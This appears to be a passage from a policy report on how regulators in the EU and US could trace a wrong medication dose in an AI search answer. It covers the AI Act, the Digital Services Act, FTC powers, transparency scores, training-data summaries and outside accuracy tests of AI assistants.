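| Query log | What the parent asked, when and where | Anthropic; Brave for the search query | Commission; Irish data protection regulator |
| Retrieved passages | What the model read | Both | Commission |
| Cached copy | Whether the page has changed since | Brave | Commission |
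| Ranking signals | Why this page came first | Brave | Commission |
| Model version and settings | Whether the model misread the passages | Anthropic | AI Office, part of the Commission |
| Safety filter record | Whether a check ran, and its result | Anthropic | Commission, including the AI Office |

With these records, an investigator could replay the answer by giving the same version of the model the same passages. If the mistake returned, the investigator could swap the stored page for the corrected one and try again. Language models vary their answers, so one replay isn't enough. If a mistake appears once in 500 answers, 100 replays have an 18% chance of reproducing it, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500.

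The records may not exist when regulators ask for them. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and search answers probably don't count as high-risk. Assistant companies that rent search may also lack records. For example, Microsoft's terms for Web IQ forbid customers to store the content, so a company that uses it may have no copy of what its model read.

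### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act distinguishes models, such as Gemini, from AI systems, such as AI Overviews, which are products built on models. It applies to any company that places models on the EU market, wherever the company is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document how they trained and tested each model and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

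The Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It normally starts by requesting documents and information. If they aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, it can test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It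 can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to withdraw the model. Model providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such tests take skilled staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

A model test would help with the syrup case only if the testers also had the passages Gemini was given. Without those passages, Gemini might give the right dose from its general knowledge, and the test would miss the error. One wrong dose also isn't a systemic risk under the Act. The EU's code of practice for these models focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, so a provider could follow it and still not test for this mistake.

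### How the 2026 amendments changed who supervises the product

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The rule didn't make the office the only supervisor, and it left open to dispute whether it applied when two subsidiaries of one group built the system and the model.

The EU changed this in July 2026 through amendments known as the digital omnibus. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. It also has exclusive charge of any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA, whoever made the model. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, the courts and some regulated products,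 but none obviously covers a search answer.

AI Overviews meet both conditions, because Google made the model and built the feature into Google Search. National authorities can no longer enforce the AI Act against Google over this feature. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

The new rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026). Under the amendments, the AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep any data and documents the office needs. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also fine a company up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails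 to answer a binding request.

The parent could therefore complain to the AI Office, which could order Google to keep the six records even before opening a formal investigation. But the Office would have difficulty finding a rule that Google had broken. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the rules that apply to AI Overviews are mainly transparency duties and bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, but an AI Overview that meets these duties could still give the wrong dose. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.

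### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA suits the syrup case better because its list of risks includes harm to public health. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission enforces the rules for these services and national authorities handle smaller ones, according to *Digital Services Act*, a law professor's summary (Peers, 2026).

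A designated company must assess the risks from its service every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for a yearly independent audit. Google filed an extra assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in Europe, according to MLex's *Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says*.

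The Commission can demand internal documents, inspect premises, and order a company to give it access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. It has already used some of these powers on AI search. In March 2024 it asked Microsoft, Google and other companies how they dealt with false answers from generative AI. Two months later, it decided that Microsoft had left out internal documents about Copilot in Bing and issued a binding demand for them.

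To prove that Google broke the DSA, the Commission would have to show more than a single wrong answer. It would have to show that Google had assessed or handled the risk of wrong medical answers badly, for instance because it knew the filter often missed questions about doses and did nothing. The penalty for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The DSA assessment is also normally the first step in supervising AI Overviews. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, calls the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for AI built into a designated service. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

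The public sees less of this material. Companies must publish reports of their assessments and audits, but they can remove confidential parts. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and presents a searchable library that Tech Policy Press built to help people use them. The European Ombudsman's decision in *Case 1746/2024/MIG* (2026) found that the Commission's refusal to release one social media platform's 2023 assessment was maladministration.

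### What researchers can get

The DSA also gives outside researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply for a company's internal data if they are studying systemic risks. A national regulator must first approve the researchers and their request.

The second route could in principle show how often AI Overviews get doses wrong, but it opened only in October 2025, 20 months late. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the group's request to Google for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. The group had also seen several AI Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he left office. Overviews on political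 topics later became rarer, but AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether its complaint to the German regulator was the reason.

By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data, and none had received any, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). That may have changed by September, when *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher to study AI Overviews.

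Access to public data is easier to enforce. A court ruling against X established that researchers have their own right to this data and can sue where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The Commission has also decided that platforms can't use contract terms against scraping to keep such researchers out, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports. A research team could therefore ask Google thousands of questions about doses and count the wrong answers. This would show how often the mistake happens, but not which of the six records explains it.

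### Which AI products the strictest DSA rules cover

The DSA has no separate category for very large AI services, a point that *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference talk. Its strictest rules cover an AI product only if the product itself counts as a platform or search engine or belongs to a designated one. The last column of this table is based on applying the wording of the AI Act's new rule to each product, not on an official list.

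| Product | Do the DSA's strictest rules apply? | Who supervises the product under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, AI Mode | Yes, through Google Search | AI Office |
| Gemini app | No | AI Office, because Google made the model |
| Copilot in Bing | Yes, through Bing | AI Office |
| Copilot in Windows, with an OpenAI model | No | National authority |
| ChatGPT | To search, from January 2027; unclear for the rest | AI Office |
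| Grok in X | Yes, through X | AI Office |
| Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram | Yes, through those platforms | AI Office |
| Claude | No | AI Office, because Anthropic made the model |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations never use web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The Commission hasn't decided whether it counts.

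The Commission is also investigating X over Grok under the DSA (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

These boundaries matter most for Google. If the parent had asked the Gemini app the same question, Google would have had no duty under the DSA to assess the risk of a wrong answer, even though the app also draws on Google's index. In its data-sharing order, the Commission treated the Gemini app as an entry point to Google Search, so it could argue that the DSA should cover the app too.

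### What US authorities can demand

No US agency has a standing duty to supervise AI search answers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, comes closest. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

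The FTC's staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In return for investing, the cloud companies received shares of revenue or equity and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Some partners also gained access to sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI companies to switch suppliers and for other developers to obtain computing power and engineers.

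The report shows how companies can get some of the effects of vertical integration by contract, without a merger. But the study took nearly a year and examined the computing layer, not how search data reach an assistant. The law also bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets.

In September 2025 the FTC issued orders that are closer to the syrup case. It required seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could require the same information about medical answers. If it suspected a company of misleading people about the reliability of its answers, it could investigate and demand the records behind a particular answer. A family suing Google could also ask a court to order the company to produce those records.

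California and New York have passed laws for the largest AI developers. California's has applied since January 2026. Its full duties cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Under the terms agreed at signing, it applies from January 2027.

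Neither law would help the parent. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so it would rarely cover an AI answer that summarises a web page.

### One responsible company, several authorities

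Integration makes evidence easier to collect. Google can't blame a search supplier for the wrong dose, and one binding order can cover all six records. When Claude uses Brave for search, the AI Office supervises Anthropic as the provider of the model and the assistant, but it would need a separate legal basis to demand Brave's ranking signals. Brave isn't a designated search engine, so the Commission's strongest DSA powers don't apply to it.

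But integration also removes a cross-check. An investigator could compare Anthropic's record of the passages with Brave's and notice any difference. With Google, the website's owner can show what the page contained, but only Google knows what its model read, and outsiders can no longer view Google's cached copy of the page.

Critics of the current system also point out that one product answers to many authorities. For an AI Overview in Europe, the Commission's DSA staff look at risks to the public, the AI Office covers the AI Act, other Commission officials deal with competition under the DMA, and the Irish data protection regulator covers personal data. In July 2026 Germany's media regulators found that German media law also applies to AI Overviews, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026). Private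 claims are possible too, as a Frankfurt court has said that Google's liability for an AI Overview isn't excluded in principle, ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports. In the UK, which has given Google special status in search, another regulator applies its own rules.

The split matters less for the Commission than it seems, because the AI Office and the DSA enforcement staff work in the same department. A more serious barrier is legal: under the omnibus, authorities can use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the other way round, only if the company agrees. Google could therefore agree only when sharing would help it. The AI Office could still ask Google for the same documents under its own powers, so the barrier mostly causes delays, but it is a bigger problem when officials don't know that a document exists and so can't ask for it.

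On balance, having one responsible company helps regulators in the EU, where a single order can reach every layer. The more serious weakness is in the company's duties, because the Commission can obtain nearly everything it needs to explain the wrong dose but can punish Google only if the mistake reflects a wider failure to manage risk.

| Authority | Power | Gap in the syrup case |
|---|---|---|
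| European Commission, DSA | Risk assessments, audits, internal documents, access to algorithms | Covers patterns of harm, not one answer; the Gemini app is outside |
| EU AI Office, models | Documentation, model tests, source code | Tests may lack the passages the model read |
| EU AI Office, products | Access, explanations, inspections, orders to keep data | Few duties apply to search answers |
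| National regulators, DSA | Approve researchers' access to internal data | No researcher had received data by May 2026 |
| Irish data protection regulator | Records containing personal data | Doesn't judge medical advice |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Information orders; investigations of deception | No regular reporting; trade secrets stay private |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Only catastrophic risks |
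| Technical committee in the US search case | Google's staff, documents and source code | Only for the court's order; findings stay confidential |

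## What providers disclose and what outside tests have found

Regulators can order a company to hand over records, but everyone else depends on what the company publishes and on outside tests of its products.

### Scores for disclosure

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs a yearly index of how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. Twelve of the questions concern the sources of training data. A company earns a point for naming its crawler, for example, and another for naming the products whose users' data it trains on.

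| Company | Owns large consumer platforms | Points for data sources (of 12) | Total score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No | 12 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 11 | 66 |
| Writer | No | 7 | 72 |
| Google | Yes | 4 | 41 |
| Meta | Yes | 4 | 31 |
| Anthropic | No | 3 | 46 |
| Amazon | Yes | 2 | 39 |
| DeepSeek | No | 2 | 32 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 2 | 26 |
| OpenAI | No | 1 | 35 |
| Mistral | No | 0 | 18 |
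| Midjourney | No | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | Yes | 0 | 14 |

(One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table fit the published average of 40.69.)

The five companies with large platforms scored 12 of a possible 60 points for data sources, or 20%. The other eight scored 36 of 96, or 38%, but 30 of those 36 points went to IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer. The remaining five scored 10%, half as much as the companies with large platforms. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give their suppliers a reason to disclose.

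The sample is too small to show whether integration makes companies more secretive. Microsoft and Apple, which each own several layers, declined to take part. Google, Amazon and Meta wrote their own reports, but the researchers compiled those for xAI, Alibaba and Anthropic from public documents and may have missed some disclosures.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the test was harder. It had 55 new questions, and some of the others had become stricter.

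Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google earned its four points for naming its crawlers and saying how to opt out, telling users whether it trains on their data, naming the models that generate its synthetic data, and explaining what that data is for. It didn't name any licensed sources or the products whose usage data it had trained on. OpenAI earned its single point for naming GPTBot and saying how to block it, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

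Google's main argument is that detailed lists of training data would help attackers plant harmful material in the data or extract private information. This is a reasonable argument against listing small websites that an attacker could edit, but it doesn't explain why Google also withheld the share of its text in each language. IBM, by contrast, answered all 12 questions.

The same refusal to disclose training data leaves outsiders with many more possible sources to rule out at Google than at OpenAI. OpenAI has few products that could supply such data, but Google has Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Android.

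### What the EU summaries added

Since that index, providers have made a second set of disclosures because the AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content. The first version of Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. By those dates, both models had been on the EU market for at least seven months. The AI Office could start enforcing the rule on 2 August. This table compares Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026).

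| Subject | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers | A link to a list of Google's crawlers | GPTBot |
| Purpose of the crawlers | Building search indexes, crawls for other products, analysis | Collecting pages that may train OpenAI's models |
| Large public datasets | Types of source, none by name | Common Crawl |
| Products that supplied user data | Google's products and services, with Gemini chats as the example | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
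| Main websites crawled | Types of site | Types of site |
| Other sources | Data that Google acquires or generates in its business, or gets from its staff | Data that OpenAI and its vendors create, such as examples of professional work |

Google's vaguest answers concern the layers that it owns and OpenAI doesn't. Its crawlers serve many products, but its training summary doesn't mention AI training among their purposes. The summary gives Gemini chats only as an example, so it's unclear whether Google also trains on data from Search or YouTube. A Gemini training document shown at the US remedies hearing listed search "sessions data", which the summary doesn't mention, according to Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google's A.I. Training*. Google told the court that it doesn't use click or query data in pre-training, so the hearing document may describe a later stage of training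 or a model for Search.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has graded 64 of these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, giving each one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) defines transparency as clear, accurate and consistent information, and usefulness as information that people can act on, for instance to enforce their rights.

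Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, while Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's for Muse Spark both got C and D+. Amazon's summary for Nova 2 Lite got C+ on both measures. The best grades went to small developers of open models, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. Among the large companies, the integrated ones did no worse than OpenAI and Anthropic.

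The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them, though that figure is probably too high, because the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google's summary names as a member of the Gemini 3 Pro family. But in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab also objects to summaries that cover a whole family, because readers can't tell which data trained which model. As of August 2026, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the EU's template asks for them.

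Nobody audits the answers companies give in the EU AI Act's training-data summaries. Maynard also points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the template has companies report whether they used a source, but not how much data came from it. A company that took 1% of its training text from its own users would tick the same box as one that took 40%.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

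Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety tests, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Developers normally publish a model card, which describes a model's training, abilities and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics thought the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

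On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini replied that the release was "experimental". She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google then published a six-page card, and a spokesperson called the accusation of broken promises "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its pledge and asked it to define clearly when it considers a model deployed (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind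 of breach of trust* (2025)).

On a strict reading, Google may have kept its promise, since the wording at issue committed companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities but didn't obviously set a deadline. One critic of the letter also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. Still, a safety report helps users most if they can read it before using the model.

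Poor documentation was not limited to integrated companies. Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". But integration let Google put an "experimental" model in front of so many people within days.

Google has since documented its models better. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists data from users of Google's products among the training sources. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers tests for severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The July 2026 training summary refers readers to individual model cards for later models in the family.

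### Documents about the model but not the product

These documents describe models, whereas most people use Gemini through a product. Google fine-tunes some models only for AI answers in Search, but it does not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode in its training summary. Neither name appears in the AI Accountability Lab's lists of published and missing summaries.

The AI Act may not require a separate summary of the training data for the Search version of Google's model, because an adapted model needs one only if it differs enough from the original to count as a new model. Google's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act covers the effects of AI Overviews, not the training behind them. Anyone who wants to know what Google trained the Search version on has only the documents for related models.

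### Tests of news and health answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest outside tests of AI assistants in 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and judged more than 3,000 answers, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

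The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, the EBU (2025) reported. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. It had serious sourcing problems in 72%, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant, according to the EBU and BBC.

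Gemini had a serious problem in 76% of its answers, but only 4 percentage points of that came from answers with acceptable sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 17 points, assuming all four gave equal numbers of answers. So Gemini failed mainly at crediting its sources. These totals don't show whether Gemini got more facts wrong than its rivals, because an answer can be both inaccurate and badly sourced.

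Owning an index doesn't explain the result. Microsoft also owns one, and Copilot's sourcing was far better than Gemini's.

The broadcasters have a stake in how assistants credit their reporting, though the journalists applied the same criteria to all four products. The results are also old. Google has since replaced the Gemini models of that time. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in a February 2025 test to 37% in this study, according to ASIS International. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* noted Google's published position that it welcomed feedback on Gemini.

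The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a narrower test in March 2025. The center gave eight chatbots extracts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each article. The researchers used only extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in the first three results. The chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 answers wrong, and more than half of Gemini's answers contained invented or broken links. Gemini often failed to link to articles that Google Search could find, possibly because it did not search for some of the questions, which would be a fault in the assistant rather than the index.

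In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that one of Google's AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which specialists said was the opposite of the right advice. Google later removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests. Such cases show that dangerous errors happen, but not how often. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8% with reasonable confidence, a study needs about 1,050 questions for each product and someone qualified to judge the answers.

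None of this suggests that owning the index made Google's answers better sourced. These tests can't rule out that it helped, though, because they compared whole products that also differ in their models and design. Google Cloud customers can ground Gemini in either Google Search or Parallel's index, so if the terms of both services allow it, a researcher could run a fairer test by asking the same model the same questions with each.

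### What outside tests miss

The easiest way for a research team to measure how often Gemini gets the dose of a children's syrup wrong is to send it a thousand questions through Google Cloud. The team can choose a version of the model and gets a record of the sources with each answer.

But the parent in Dublin saw an AI Overview. Google had adapted the model behind it for Search, could give it material that Cloud customers don't get, and decided whether to show an answer. A filter may also have checked the question first. The team might therefore find no errors through Google Cloud even if AI Overviews gave wrong doses, or find many errors that Google's filter would have caught. Companies can also save money by serving a compressed copy of a model, which may answer differently. The index includes a question on whether they disclose this.

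If the team instead types its questions into Google Search, it tests the right product but cannot control it. Google can change the model or the ranking at any time without notice, so a two-week test may mix several versions. The team sees the links under the answer but not the passages the model read, so it cannot tell whether a mistake came from the page or the model.

The team's accounts also have no history or connected inbox for AI Mode to use. A parent whose inbox holds a pharmacy receipt for the stronger syrup might get the correct dose, but a receipt for another child's medicine might cause a new mistake. Researchers could study this with volunteers or with accounts full of invented data, but both methods are slow, and volunteers would have to expose private information.

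Outside researchers have no access to the versions that companies use internally. Google told CRFM that some independent groups test early versions of its models and can turn the safety filters down or off, but it didn't name the groups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't publish the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their safety tests. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM did.

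### Whether integration helps safety

The case for integration is that the owner of many services can see misuse that a smaller company would miss. If Google notices a new kind of fraud in Gmail, it can look for it in Search, Android and Gemini. When Google corrects a bad medical page in its index, every product that uses the index can benefit. A company that rents search from a supplier has to persuade the supplier to make the correction.

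An integrated company can also release a model in stages on its own products. Google told Wan and colleagues that it may start with internal tests, move to trusted outside testers and then open the model to a small portion of its users. A fault found early reaches few people. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can skip most of those stages when it wants to move fast.

The case against vertical integration is that errors spread as easily as corrections. If each of the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews saw ten answers a month and one in a thousand was wrong, people would see 25 million wrong answers a month. With several independent suppliers, one company's ranking mistake would affect fewer people, and someone who compared two assistants might notice it. Rivals that draw on Google's results would still repeat some of its mistakes.

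Whether integration helps safety depends on who finds the errors. If Google's own staff find nearly all of them, being able to fix them in one place is a clear advantage. But in the health case, journalists found the errors, and Google removed some of the answers afterwards. The removal shows how quickly a single owner can act, but outsiders could not tell whether Google had corrected the underlying fault or only hidden the answers to the searches in the article. Integration is more likely to help safety if outsiders can test the product and see enough to trace the cause of errors.

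### Whether sharing data speeds up a race

The orders that make Google share search data could also make AI less safe. If the data bring more companies close to the leaders, each may feel more pressure to release models quickly and test them less. Bankston's phrase about a race to the bottom describes this fear, and Google's hasty release of Gemini 2.5 Pro fits it. On this view, a market with one strong company that can take its time may be safer than one with ten companies under pressure to release quickly.

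Search data mainly improve how an assistant finds pages, and even Google decided against using them in pre-training. The orders will therefore probably do little to speed up the development of more capable models.

The data could speed up competition in AI search, and companies might then check medical or news answers less carefully. But better retrieval would also prevent some errors, for instance by ranking the page about the right syrup above the page about the wrong one. Which effect is larger will depend partly on whether anyone measures the accuracy of answers before and after the data arrive.
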